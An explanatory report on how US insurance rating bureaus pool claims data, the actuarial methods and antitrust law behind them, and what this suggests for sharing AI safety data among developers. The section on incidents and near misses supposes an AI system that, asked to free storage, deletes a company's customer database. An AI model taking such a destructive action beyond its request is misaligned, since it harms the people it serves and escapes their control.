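# Lessons from insurance rating bureaus for shared safety data among AI developers

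## What is an insurance rating bureau, and why compare AI safety data with it?

Insurance companies in the United States compete for customers, but they also pool their records of past claims through shared bodies and use the combined data to work out prices. Rating bureaus, the older kind of shared body, set prices for their member insurers and often required them to charge those prices. The bodies that replaced them still pool the records but generally leave the final price to each insurer. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers have recently started to share safety information with their competitors, and some worry that this could break the laws against collusion.

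Insurers pool records because they have to price a policy before they know what it will cost them, and most see too few claims to make a good estimate on their own. Unlike a manufacturer, which knows most of its costs before its product reaches the market, an insurer sometimes learns what a policy cost only years after it has expired. Thompson (2006), then a senior vice president of a company that sells pooled data to insurers, told the Senate that general liability insurance for businesses has more than 1,100 classes, from hardware stores to coal mines. Even a large insurer may have little experience in a particular class or state.

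Suppose an insurer covers 100 hardware stores, and each store has a 1 in 100 chance of a claim in any year. The insurer expects one claim a year. It will see none in about 37 years out of 100 and two or more in about 26, so a single year's record is a poor guide to the true risk. If 100 such insurers combine their records, they have 10,000 stores and expect 100 claims a year. If the claims are independent, the actual number will fall between 80 and 120 about 95 percent of the time.

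Thompson had a stake in this, since he was asking the Senate to leave insurers' legal protection alone. GAO's *Ultimate Effects of McCarran-Ferguson Federal Antitrust Exemption on Insurer Activity are Unclear* (2005), a briefing from the audit office of Congress, supports his basic point that a single insurer is unlikely to have enough data in every line it sells. But some experts told GAO they doubted that insurance is unique, because banks also face uncertain future costs and have no such protection. Scarce data therefore explains why insurers pool what they have, but it does not settle whether they need special legal treatment.

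An AI developer has a similar gap in its knowledge. It can study its own models' failures, but a serious failure may be so rare that the developer sees it once or never, while a competitor has already seen it and found a fix. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that developers who disclose failures to each other would learn faster and repeat fewer mistakes, and that joint testing would expose blind spots specific to one company. Felstead does not estimate the size of these benefits, whereas insurers can calculate how much more precise an estimate becomes when they pool data.

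### The insurance bodies

Most states once required insurers by law to belong to a designated rating bureau and use its rates and policy forms, according to the *rating bureau* entry in IRMI's insurance glossary. Thompson described insurance cartels of the early and middle twentieth century that ran "stamping offices", which made sure members kept to the agreed rates, rules and forms. IRMI still uses "rating bureau" for present-day bodies whose products are mostly optional, and GAO calls the same bodies "rating organizations".

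State insurance laws now generally call rating bureaus advisory organizations. An advisory organization is a state-licensed body that pools data and issues cost estimates and policy wording, which insurers may use or ignore. Its main product is the loss cost, the estimated amount per insured unit needed to pay claims and cover the cost of handling them. Each insurer adds its own expenses and profit to reach a price. A suggested price that already includes expenses and profit is called an advisory rate.

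The legal definitions differ in ways that affect who needs a license:

- The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators draft model laws, covers any entity that has two or more member insurers, or that two or more insurers control, and that helps insurers with ratemaking. PropertyCasualty360's *Get to know insurance advisory organizations, statistical agents* (2018) quotes this definition.
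- A rival model law, NCOIL's *Property/Casualty Insurance Modernization Act* (2026), comes from a council of state legislators and sets the number at five unrelated members.
- Nebraska's statute, which FindLaw (2024) reproduces, also covers a body that makes the same loss cost or policy form filings available to two or more insurers, whether or not insurers own it.

Unlike an advisory organization, which serves insurers that want help with pricing, a statistical agent serves the regulator. NAIC's *Model Regulation to Require Reporting of Statistical Data* (2004) defines a statistical agent as an entity that the state insurance commissioner designates to collect statistics from insurers and report on them to the commissioner. Under the regulation, insurers must report their data to a designated agent, and the commissioner may see everything the agent collects for this purpose. One company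 can be both an advisory organization and a statistical agent, and many states do not recognize statistical agents as a separate category.

Two bodies dominate the American system. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which began in 1971, works mainly in property and casualty insurance, such as home, car and business liability cover. It is both an advisory organization and a statistical agent. By the time of Thompson's testimony in 2006, it was a for-profit corporation that insurers no longer controlled, and it was licensed in all fifty states. The National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI) works in workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work. In 2005, GAO described it as a nonprofit that provided some services in 38 states, with insurers' representatives holding about two-thirds of its board seats. The NAIC counted 25 such organizations in the country at that time.

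### The antitrust rules for competitors

A shared body that helps competitors set prices raises antitrust concerns, and Congress gave insurers a limited exemption in 1945. AI developers have no equivalent exemption, so the first law to consider is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its guide to the antitrust laws that the Supreme Court long ago limited this ban to unreasonable restraints.

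Section 1 applies to agreements. Felstead notes that a developer is unlikely to violate it by deciding entirely on its own to postpone a model, even if the public is pressing every developer to postpone theirs.

Where there is an agreement, courts usually apply one of two tests. Under the per se rule, some conduct is illegal with no defense or justification allowed. This rule normally covers agreements to fix prices, divide markets, rig bids or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They would normally judge a joint research venture this way.

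It is less clear which benefits count. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of replies to a question about AI safety, cited a Supreme Court decision on the National Society of Professional Engineers and warned that agencies and courts may have no authority to offset a loss of competition with a gain in safety. If that reading is right, it would not be enough for developers to show that their cooperation makes AI safer. They would have to show that it helps competition, or at least does not harm it.

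Boycotts have caused trouble in insurance. Any company may decide on its own not to do business with another, but competitors who agree to refuse together may be running an illegal group boycott, especially if they have market power. In one example from the FTC, trial lawyers in the District of Columbia jointly stopped representing poor criminal defendants until the District raised their fees. The Supreme Court upheld the FTC's ruling against them in 1990. A data pool could raise the same issue if its members agreed not to deal with a company that stayed outside it.

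Several parties can enforce these rules. The Department of Justice and the FTC both bring civil cases, but only the Department can prosecute crimes. A company convicted under the Sherman Act faces a fine of up to $100 million, or more if the gains or losses were large enough, and an individual faces up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for clear and intentional violations. State attorneys general and private parties can also sue. Private parties may recover treble damages, so customers who prove a loss of $10 million can collect $30 million. If the federal agencies decided not to object to a data pool, that alone would not prevent a customer from suing.

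### How shared information can help competitors collude

Competitors can coordinate without an explicit agreement. According to *Information sharing in competition policy* (2026), a background paper by the OECD secretariat, coordination usually requires three things: a common understanding of what each company should do, a way to see whether any company departs from it, and a believable threat of punishment, such as a price war against the company that cheated. Information about competitors makes all three easier. For example, a company that loses sales can use it to check whether demand fell or a competitor secretly cut its price.

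Example – Concrete prices in Denmark

To increase competition, Denmark published the prices that individual companies charged for ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Within a year, average prices of the reported grades rose by 15 to 20 percent. Economists who studied the case concluded that publication had probably weakened price competition, though nobody alleged an explicit cartel. Denmark later dropped the publication requirement.

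The Danish figures identified each company and its actual prices, which is close to the worst case for collusion. Combining many companies' data reduces the danger but does not always remove it. The OECD paper cites a theoretical model in which even total sales figures allow near-perfect collusion, because each company can infer from them what the others are doing.

The antitrust risk of sharing data depends heavily on its subject. Competitively sensitive information means facts that would help rivals coordinate, such as future prices, costs or release dates. The FTC charged the chief executives of two hair transplant companies over an exchange of information about future products, price floors, discounts and expansion plans. By contrast, the FTC and the Department of Justice have said that sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The OECD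 paper likewise treats safety and technical information as generally lower risk, as long as it is unconnected to matters on which companies might coordinate.

Most AI safety data looks closer to the cyber threat information than to the hair transplant exchange, but a single report can contain both kinds. For example, a developer might give a technical description of a dangerous failure in a model and also mention the model's March launch date, which is competitively sensitive.

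### Incidents, near misses and evaluations

Three kinds of AI safety record matter for a data pool:

- An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or took a serious unintended action. For example, a user asks an AI system to free up storage space, and it deletes a company's customer database.
- A near miss is an event that could have become an incident. In the same example, the system proposes to delete the database, but an engineer reads the plan and stops it in time.
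- An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. For example, a developer gives a model a fixed set of requests for help with a cyberattack and counts how many it fulfills.

Incidents and near misses happen while people are using a model, so a developer learns of them only if somebody notices and reports them. But a developer can run an evaluation at any time, including on a competitor's model. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal evaluations on the other's public models.

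The line between an incident and a near miss will not always be clear. If the system issues the command to delete the database and a permission setting blocks it, one developer might record an incident and another a near miss, so their totals would not be comparable. Insurers faced the same problem, and one of the basic tasks of their shared bodies is to standardize the categories before anyone adds up the figures.

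### Sharing data and agreeing to slow down

Developers who share safety data tell each other about incidents and test results, and each then decides alone how to respond. Coordinated delay is an agreement among developers to postpone or limit the training or release of AI models. People often treat the two as one subject in public debate.

The Chamber of Commerce collection, for example, has "safety cooperation" in its title, but its experts answered a question about competing companies that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption. Their answers are useful evidence about coordinated delay, but much weaker evidence about pooled incident reports, which the question did not mention.

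The events of September 2026 mixed the two further. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in one essay for both an industry-wide slowdown and a narrow government waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported that subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued within days. They alleged that the companies had agreed on the pace of development, and said this would make their subscriptions less valuable.

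A contract to pause development and an exchange of information carry very different legal risks. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat the contract as a restriction of output, which courts normally judge under the per se rule. The legality of an information exchange depends mainly on what the companies share and how they share it. The legal risk is far greater if the exchange leads to an agreement on price or output.

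Some proposals deliberately combine sharing safety data with agreeing on conduct. Felstead describes a plan by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other developers are then notified and pause work on similar models. If one contract requires developers both to share this safety data and to pause, the shared test results trigger the pause, and a court would be unlikely to examine the sharing and the pause separately.

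In insurance, a joint forecast of future claims falls between sharing data, such as records of past claims, and agreeing on conduct, such as a rule that members must charge the bureau's price. The forecast is only advice, but it covers a large part of the final price. Most of the experts GAO consulted thought courts would be more likely to find a violation in joint forecasting than in the joint collection of past data. An AI pool would face a similar choice if it went beyond reporting how often a failure occurs and began to recommend how long its members should hold a model back.

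AI developers may be able to pool incident reports and evaluation results under existing antitrust law, or they may need a legal structure like the one insurers have. If they need one, the history of insurance rating bureaus may help show which rules keep the data useful without letting developers use the pool to exclude competitors or agree on delays.

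## How does an insurance data pool work?

An insurance data pool combines many insurers' records of past claims to estimate what future claims will cost. Some of the work only describes past claims, and the rest is forecasting. Who can see each insurer's records along the way also matters.

### Common classes and policy wording

Insurers have to sort their customers the same way before anyone can combine their claims data. Suppose one insurer classes a shop that sells tools and propane as a hardware store, and another classes a similar shop as a fuel dealer. Their combined figures for hardware stores would mix different risks. Bodies such as ISO therefore set standard risk classes and write standard policy forms.

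The wording of the policies has to match too. *The McCarran-Ferguson Act* (Danzon 1992) points out that pooled losses make a forecast more precise only if they come from policies with similar provisions. For example, if one insurer covers injuries from rented ladders and another excludes them, the first will report more losses from the same kind of store, and the average will not fit either policy.

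Insurers and regulators can see the classes and forms. Thompson told the Senate that ISO typically files its forms and rules with state regulators for review or approval, and that insurers may use all or part of the text. However, some experts told GAO that standardization might keep new insurers or products out of the market.

### The statistical plan and the data checks

A statistical plan specifies what insurers report. The *New Hampshire Code of Administrative Rules* defines it as a statistical agent's system for collecting information from insurers, including exposure, coverage and classification. Exposure is the amount of risk an insurer has taken on, measured in units such as one insured car for one year.

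Under a plan, an insurer's record for a hardware store might include the class code, the state, the coverage limit, the store's annual sales, the premium and the amount paid on each claim. This record shows what the insurer charged in the past, but it does not have to include what the insurer plans to charge next year.

At this stage, the statistical agent sees each insurer's records and the regulator may see them too, but competitors do not. The agent then looks for errors. The New Hampshire Insurance Department requires agents to screen the data for "reasonableness, apparent accuracy and completeness". An agent might question a claim that predates the policy or a $9 million premium for a small shop.

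Agents can also compare the records with an insurer's accounts. The Massachusetts Division of Insurance's *Code of Massachusetts Regulations* requires this for lines of insurance that insurers report on the same basis in both. The comparison uses Page 14 of the insurer's annual statement, which lists its premiums and losses in the state by line of business. If Page 14 shows $10 million of premium and the agent has received records for only $8 million, the agent knows that something is missing. AAIS, another statistical agent, offers insurers help with the same comparison every year, according to its product page *Statistical Data Management*.

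This check is good at finding omissions but weaker against deliberate false reporting. If an insurer puts the same false figure in its accounts and its statistical records, the two will match. NAIC's *Statistical Handbook of Data Available to Insurance Regulators* (2012) does prohibit intentionally inaccurate coding.

### Combining the records

Suppose the insurers in a pool report $40 million in losses, including the cost of handling claims, on 200,000 insured units. The average loss is $200 per unit.

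The pool's staff can see which insurer supplied which records, but the other insurers receive only combined figures. According to Thompson, ISO does not publish any single insurer's information, and insurers cannot see each other's data through ISO. ISO gives insurers detailed statistics behind its estimates so that they can do their own analysis.

Combined figures can still reveal a competitor's data if too few insurers contribute. If only two insurers cover coal mines in a state, each can subtract its own losses from the total and learn the other's. A pool can avoid this by combining several states or years, but this makes its figures less specific.

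ISO often has to combine data to get a reliable estimate. Thompson said that, even with a large pooled database, it usually takes several years of data from all jurisdictions to estimate the losses of an individual class.

A pool may not cover the whole market. In 2005, the insurers that gave data to ISO had about 35 percent of the personal insurance market and 60 to 65 percent of the commercial market, according to GAO. If the insurers outside a pool have safer customers, the pool's average loss will be higher than the whole market's.

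### Loss development

Recent policies appear to cost insurers less than they eventually will, because some claims have not been filed yet and others are still open. In general liability insurance, Danzon put the average gap between pricing a policy and paying its claims at around five years. For products that may cause slow-growing cancers, the gap could be twenty years or more.

Actuaries, who estimate insurance risks and prices, adjust for these late claims through loss development. They look at how the recorded losses on older policies grew over time. Suppose those losses typically grew by 15 percent in the second year, 6 percent in the third and another 2.5 percent after that. Multiplying 1.15 by 1.06 and 1.025 gives a development factor of about 1.25, which raises the average loss in the example from $200 to $250 per unit.

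The method assumes that new claims will follow the old pattern. If a court ruling lets more people sue over old injuries, the factor will be too low. If insurers start settling claims faster, more of the losses will show up early and the factor will be too high.

### Trending

Loss development estimates the full cost of policies that insurers have already sold. Trending then projects that cost into the period when the new policies will be in force. If costs grow by 5 percent a year for two years, the $250 in the example becomes $275.63, which is the loss cost. The 5 percent might consist of a 1 percent rise in the number of claims per unit and a 4 percent rise in the average claim.

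Thompson explained that ISO also uses trending earlier in the process, to bring data from different years to a common level before combining them. For example, ISO might adjust losses from 2002 and 2003 to 2004 levels so that the older years do not lower the average.

Actuaries need more than a general inflation forecast to choose the trend. Thompson listed changes in deductibles, policy limits and people's readiness to sue, as well as events unlikely to recur. GAO added economic forecasts, expected medical costs and perceptions of judges' temperament.

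Some of these depend on judgment, which affects the result. In the example, the loss cost would be about $265 with a trend of 3 percent instead of 5, and about $286 with 7 percent. Two insurers with the same past data could arrive at estimates $21 apart. If both adopt the pool's forecast, that difference disappears, which is one reason joint trending attracts more legal suspicion than joint collection of past data.

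ISO's own actuaries develop and trend the losses. Insurers see the results when ISO makes them available.

### From the loss cost to a price

ISO submits its loss costs to state regulators and offers them to insurers. Until 1990 it published full advisory rates, but now each insurer has to work out its own price.

Suppose an insurer needs 30 percent of the premium for expenses and profit. The other 70 percent has to cover the loss cost, so the insurer divides $275.63 by 0.70 and charges $393.75. If it instead added 30 percent to the loss cost, it would charge too little. The price would be $358.31, leaving only $250.82 for claims after expenses and profit.

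A more efficient insurer that needs only 20 percent of the premium divides the same loss cost by 0.80 and charges $344.53, which is $49 less than the first insurer. Insurers can therefore still compete on their expenses and profit, but the shared estimate accounts for 70 cents of every premium dollar at the first insurer and 80 cents at the second.

Insurers can also compete by adjusting the loss cost. If an insurer expects its own customers to cost 10 percent less than the pool's average, it can start from $248.06. But it is hard to know whether its customers are safer or it has just been lucky.

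### How much weight an insurer's own data deserves

Actuaries deal with this through credibility, a weight between 0 and 1 that an insurer gives to its own data. The rest of the weight goes to another estimate, such as the pool's loss cost. If Z is the credibility, then:

Estimate = Z × the insurer's own figure + (1 − Z) × the pool's figure

The classical method gives an insurer's data full weight once it has 1,082 claims. Below that, the square-root rule applies:

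Z = √(number of claims ÷ 1,082)

An insurer with 100 claims gives its own records a weight of about 0.30. If those records point to a cost of $320 per unit and the pool's loss cost is $275.63, its combined estimate will be about $289. The insurer does this calculation privately, and its competitors do not see the result.

The figure of 1,082 comes from asking for a 90 percent probability that the number of claims will be within 5 percent of its expected value. If claims follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of random events, and the insurer expects n claims, the standard deviation of the count is √n. About 90 percent of outcomes fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the expected number. The standard therefore requires that:

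1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n

Solving this gives n = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)², or about 1,082.

The square-root rule follows from the same idea. With 100 claims, the count will be within about 16 percent of its expected value 90 percent of the time. A weight of 0.30 reduces that error's effect on the combined estimate to about 5 percent, the limit under the full standard.

The method makes several assumptions:

- Claims are independent of each other, so that one claim does not make another more likely.
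- The insured customers have similar risks.
- Claims follow a Poisson distribution, and a normal curve is a good enough approximation to it.
- Only the number of claims matters, and their size does not.

The assumption about claim size is the least realistic. Mayerson, Jones and Bowers noted in 1968 that nearly all earlier papers on credibility in their society's journal had ignored the size of claims. *A Note on Full Credibility for Estimating Claim Frequency* accepts 1,082 claims as a standard for estimating how often claims occur, provided the customers are similar and their claims are independent. But it agrees that the conventional standards are inadequate for estimating total cost.

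Allowing for variation in claim size raises the number of claims needed for full weight. In a worked problem from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2012), the standard deviation of claim sizes is 1.5 times the average claim, which multiplies the number needed by 1 + 1.5², to about 3,500. An insurer with 100 claims would then get a weight of only 0.17, and its estimate in the earlier example would fall from $289 to about $283.

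The probability of 90 percent and the margin of 5 percent are also conventions. Raising the probability to 95 percent would raise the standard to about 1,537 claims. JuliaActuary's *Bayesian vs Limited Fluctuation Experience Analysis* criticizes the method for ignoring available information. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* describes other methods that also account for how much the true risk varies between groups.

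Even so, some insurers can learn little alone under the classical standard. The insurer with 100 hardware stores and one expected claim a year would have about ten claims after a decade, enough for a weight of 0.10. A pool of 10,000 stores would reach 1,082 claims in about eleven years. Small insurers gain the most from pooling, but Danzon argued that the largest also benefit in unpredictable lines of insurance, especially in states where they have few customers.

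### What a pool costs

The only available figures for the cost of ISO's work come from ISO itself. Thompson told the Senate that ISO spent more than $11 million in 2005 to produce loss costs, rules and forms for general liability insurance, a single line with more than 1,100 classes. That figure excludes what ISO had spent over the years on computers and expertise. ISO employed more than 150 actuaries across all its work.

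A typical insurer that operated in 25 states and collected $50 million a year in general liability premiums paid ISO about $75,000 for these materials, or 0.15 cents per dollar of premium. If the insurer had to spend $11 million to do the work itself, that would take 22 percent of its premiums.

Thompson argued that even part of this cost would wipe out the insurer's profit, which he put at nearly $4.4 million. That figure is inconsistent with his testimony that the industry's average profit margin over the five years to 2004 was a little over half of 9.1 percent, which would give a profit closer to $2.5 million. The smaller figure would strengthen his argument, since even less of the cost would wipe out the profit.

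But the comparison assumes that an insurer without ISO would have to repeat much of ISO's work. The insurer might instead hire a consultant, buy from another pool or cover fewer classes.

The figures are now twenty years old. ISO has since become part of Verisk Analytics, a data company that has been publicly traded since 2009. Verisk still supplies loss costs and policy forms under the ISO name.

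### When contributors misreport

A pool's estimates are only as accurate as the records insurers send it. If the insurers in the example left out a tenth of their losses, the loss cost would fall from $275.63 to $248.06, and every insurer that relied on it would charge too little.

The best documented case of misreporting involves American International Group (AIG), one of the largest sellers of workers' compensation insurance. It concerns a different kind of pool, in which insurers share losses as well as data. Some employers cannot find an insurer willing to cover them, often because their work is dangerous. States require insurers in the ordinary market to cover these employers, and many insurers do so by joining the National Workers Compensation Reinsurance Pool, which NCCI administers.

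The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois explains in *American International Group, Inc. v. ACE INA Holdings, Inc.* (2010) how NCCI divided the pool's losses. NCCI calculated each insurer's share by dividing its workers' compensation premiums in the ordinary market, as reported in its annual accounts, by the total for all members. An insurer with 10 percent of the premiums in a state therefore paid 10 percent of the pool's losses there. If it reported less premium, it paid less and the other members paid more.

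Example – How underreporting shifts losses

Suppose five insurers each collect $100 million in premiums and split their pool's losses in proportion to the premiums they report. If the pool loses $50 million, each should pay $10 million. But if one insurer reports only $60 million, the reported total falls to $460 million, so that insurer pays about $6.5 million and each of the other four pays about $10.9 million.

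An examination led by eight states found that AIG had reported $2.12 billion of workers' compensation premium as premium for general liability or commercial vehicle insurance (Idaho Department of Insurance, *Consent Order*, February 2011). AIG agreed to correct its reports from 1985 onward. The false reports had also put premium in the wrong states, because insurers report workers' compensation premium in the state where employees work but often report liability premium in the state where the customer is based. The correction increased AIG's total premium in Texas by $99.8 million and reduced it in New York by $94.7 million.

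The examiners also reviewed a random sample of 100 contracts from the two AIG divisions that whistleblowers had complained about. In over 90 percent of the contracts with enough records to judge, AIG had broken the rules on filing policy forms, generally through side agreements that changed the terms of the filed policies. A regulator or data pool that looked only at the standard forms would not have known what AIG was really covering.

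The other insurers in the pool lost the most money, about $375 million including interest by the examiners' estimate. AIG agreed to pay them $450 million in a settlement that Judge Gettleman approved in *Safeco Insurance Company of America et al v. American International Group, Inc* (2012). The extra $75 million reflected how serious the misconduct was and how long it had lasted. The states also lost tax revenue, because they taxed workers' compensation premiums at a higher rate than liability premiums (Missouri Department of Insurance, *Financial giant AIG pays $1 million in fines*, 2012). AIG paid them a $100 million fine and about $46.5 million in back taxes and assessments.

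The size of the other insurers' losses remains uncertain. Consultants had earlier estimated them at $301.2 million with interest, relying on AIG's own figures for the misreported premium (Insurance Journal, 2006). The insurers who sued had asked for about $3.1 billion, according to *Safeco Insurance Company of America v. American International Group, Inc.* (Easterbrook, 2013). The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided which figure was right.

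AIG's managers knew about the false reporting long before regulators did. Its chief legal officer warned senior management in 1992, and whistleblowers later wrote to the chief executive and the chief financial officer. Insurance Journal (2005) reported that an AIG document from the early 1990s had put the benefit to the company at tens of millions of dollars a year. The false reporting came to light only in 2005, when the New York Attorney General was investigating AIG over other matters.

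Comparing AIG's statistical records with Page 14 might not have exposed the false reporting, because Page 14 was wrong too. AIG's settlement required it to file corrected versions with the states. The investigations did not establish that the false figures distorted NCCI's loss costs, so the case is evidence about the reliability of insurers' reports, not about errors in pooled forecasts.

AIG had a strong reason to underreport its premiums, because the reported figures determined what it owed. An insurer that only contributes data for a forecast has less to gain from a false report. A pool for AI safety data would give developers a similar reason to underreport if it charged or restricted them according to how many incidents they reported.

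NCCI also had trouble enforcing the rules. It sued AIG on behalf of the pool's members, but in 2009 the court dismissed the suit because NCCI had no standing to bring it. Individual insurers had to sue instead. AIG replied that several of them had underreported their premiums too, and that some had used their seats on the pool's board to block an investigation of anyone except AIG. In 2010 the court let many of these claims go ahead without deciding whether they were true. Gettleman noted that the pool had spent about $47 million on the litigation by January 2012.

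## What does the insurance antitrust exemption allow?

Property and casualty insurers can pool data on past losses and forecast future losses together with little risk under federal antitrust law. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts their conduct if it is the business of insurance, state law regulates it, and it involves no boycott, coercion or intimidation. Courts have applied the first condition strictly and the second leniently.

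### Why Congress created the exemption

For 75 years, the Supreme Court did not regard insurance as commerce, so insurers needed no antitrust exemption. The Sherman Act rests on Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), the Court upheld a Virginia law that required out-of-state insurers to post a bond before selling policies there. It reasoned that insurance policies are contracts to compensate customers for losses and are not shipped between states like goods. It took the same view in later cases, including a 1913 case over a Montana tax.

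All these cases concerned the powers of the states. In *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944), the Court had to decide for the first time whether an Act of Congress could apply to insurance sold across state lines.

The prosecution began partly because a state had asked for help. Hansen (1957), then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, recalled in his speech *Important Questions of the Day (Antitrust)* that Missouri's attorney general had tried and failed to stop rate-fixing conspiracies. The Department had also received complaints about boycotts in the southeastern states. It charged the association, nearly 200 member companies and 27 individuals with conspiring to fix prices and monopolize the market for fire insurance and related lines in Alabama, Florida, Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Virginia.

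According to the indictment:

- The members fixed premiums and the commissions they paid to agents.
- They cut off other insurers from reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover part of their own losses.
- If an independent agent also represented a nonmember, the members stopped letting that agent sell their policies.
- They threatened to boycott customers who bought insurance from nonmembers.
- Rating and inspection bureaus in five of the six states policed the scheme.

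The members allegedly controlled 90 percent of the fire insurance and related lines that stock (shareholder-owned) companies sold in the six states. Their share of the whole market was smaller, because mutual (policyholder-owned) companies also sold fire insurance. Nationally, stock companies collected about 85 percent of fire insurers' premiums. If their share was the same in the six states, the members had about 77 percent of the market there.

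The Supreme Court did not decide whether any of this was true. The defendants had argued that the alleged conduct was not a crime, even if it had happened, because insurance was not commerce. The trial court agreed and dismissed the indictment without a trial. The Supreme Court reversed, pointing to the money that constantly crossed state lines. Between 1931 and 1941, agents in the six states collected $488 million in premiums for stock fire insurers and sent most of it to home offices elsewhere. The ruling is good authority that the Sherman Act applies to insurance, but the account of the boycotts comes from prosecutors.

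Thirty-five states had asked the Court to rule for the insurers, and many people now feared that the states would lose their power to tax and regulate insurance. Less than three weeks later, the House of Representatives passed a bill to exempt insurers completely from the antitrust laws, but Congress as a whole rejected that approach. The NAIC proposed a narrower bill that listed seven kinds of cooperation among insurers to be exempted from the Sherman Act. In its report, the NAIC argued that small insurers could not judge risks accurately without combined statistics. The final Act drew heavily on the NAIC's bill but replaced the list with general conditions.

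Senator Ferguson told the Senate that the bill was meant to permit rating bureaus. He and his colleagues objected to "the fixing of rates without statutory authority in the States". Congress therefore suspended most of the antitrust laws for insurance until June 30, 1948, so that the states could pass their own laws. Boycotts remained illegal during the suspension.

### The business of insurance

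The Act does not define "the business of insurance". At first, courts exempted almost everything an insurance company did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Limiting McCarran-Ferguson Act's Antitrust Exemption for the "Business of Insurance"* (2010). That began to change in 1969, when the Supreme Court held that a merger of two insurers could be challenged under federal securities law even though Arizona had approved it. The Court said Congress had been concerned with the relationship between an insurer and its policyholders.

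Ten years later, in *Group Life & Health Insurance Co. v. Royal Drug Co.*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered agreements between Blue Shield of Texas and pharmacies. At a pharmacy that had signed an agreement, a Blue Shield customer paid $2 for a prescription, and Blue Shield reimbursed the pharmacy for its cost of acquiring the drug. At any other pharmacy, the customer paid the full price and could recover 75 percent of the amount above $2 from Blue Shield. For a $10 prescription, the customer would pay $4 after reimbursement instead of $2. Eighteen owners of independent pharmacies sued, alleging that the agreements fixed prices and drove customers away from them.

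The Court held, by five votes to four, that the agreements were not exempt. Blue Shield took on risk when it promised to pay for its customers' drugs, but its contracts with pharmacies only reduced the cost of keeping that promise. The Court pointed out that the Act exempts the business of insurance, not the "business of insurers". If lower costs were enough, nearly every decision by an insurance company would be exempt.

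The Court did not decide whether the pharmacy agreements were illegal. Conduct outside the exemption gets the same antitrust review as conduct in any other industry and may be found legal.

In *Union Labor Life Insurance Co. v. Pireno* (1982), an insurer had asked a committee of a chiropractors' association to review chiropractors' bills. A chiropractor alleged that the committee was a means of fixing prices. The U.S. Supreme Court again refused the exemption, and it set out three criteria for the business of insurance:

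- whether the practice transfers or spreads a policyholder's risk
- whether it is an integral part of the relationship between the insurer and the policyholder
- whether only companies in the insurance industry take part.

The exemption still protects insurers' joint work on pricing. In *Royal Drug*, the Supreme Court described this work as what Congress and the industry had mainly wanted to exempt, and courts have generally treated joint ratemaking by property and casualty insurers as the business of insurance. Other agreements among insurers are less clearly protected. In 1985 a federal court in Maryland concluded that dividing up markets was probably not the business of insurance, since companies in any industry can do it. The Congressional Research Service found no case in which anyone had argued that the exemption covers bid rigging.

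### Regulation by state law

The second condition is state regulation. Under a proviso in the U.S. Code's *Regulation of Insurance* (2023), the antitrust laws apply to insurance "to the extent that such business is not regulated by State Law". The proviso does not specify how much regulation is enough.

In 1957, Hansen told insurance agents that rating bureaus were lawful if a state both authorized and effectively supervised them. The Supreme Court applied a less demanding standard the following year in a case about insurance advertising. It found the condition met because the states had banned unfair advertising and given their regulators power to enforce the ban, and it declined to examine how well the regulators used that power.

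Most later courts have followed this approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Courts Narrow McCarran-Ferguson Antitrust Exemption for "Business of Insurance"* (2009) reports that it is usually enough for a state insurance department to have authority over a practice, even if it never uses that authority. A federal court in Florida disagreed in 1982 and said judges must make some inquiry into whether the state's regulation is adequate.

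This leniency makes the exemption much broader than Ferguson's remarks might suggest. If a state regulator has the power to reject an advisory organization's loss costs but approves every filing unread, the insurers will probably still meet the second condition.

### Boycott, coercion and intimidation

The McCarran-Ferguson Act leaves the Sherman Act in force against any agreement or act of "boycott, coercion, or intimidation", even when the conduct is part of the business of insurance and regulated by a state.

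Insurers argued that this exception protected only other insurers and their agents. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *St. Paul Fire & Marine Insurance Co. v. Barry* (1978), a case brought by doctors and patients in Rhode Island, where four companies sold malpractice insurance. In 1975 the largest, St. Paul, stopped renewing policies that covered anything a doctor did during the policy year, however late the patient sued. It offered only policies that covered claims made while the policy was in force. A doctor who practiced for a single year now had to keep buying insurance for years afterward, instead of buying it once.

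The doctors alleged that the other three companies had agreed not to sell any type of insurance to St. Paul's customers, leaving those customers no choice but to accept St. Paul's terms. The Court held that such an agreement would be a boycott and that policyholders could sue over it. As in 1944, the Court ruled before any trial and had to assume that the allegations were true. It also noted that the alleged agreement appeared to fall outside any arrangement that Rhode Island law had set up.

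The boycott exception allows suits only under the Sherman Act. The doctors had accepted that Rhode Island regulated the insurance business, so they could not also sue under the Clayton Act, another antitrust statute. In *Hartford Fire*, the Court later narrowed what counts as a boycott, so insurers may jointly insist on some contract terms without losing the exemption.

Example – The three conditions in practice

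If several insurers send their hardware store claims to a licensed advisory organization, which forecasts a loss cost, the arrangement is probably exempt. If the same insurers agree with builders on what to pay for repairs after a fire, the agreement resembles the one between Blue Shield and the pharmacies, and ordinary antitrust law probably applies. If they agree to refuse all insurance to any store that has bought a policy from an outsider, they are probably organizing a boycott, which is not exempt even if the state regulates them.

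### What the states added

The federal exemption depends on state regulation, and states have regulated pooling in different ways. They license rating organizations and can also examine them. A group of states jointly examined ISO as of the end of 2011.

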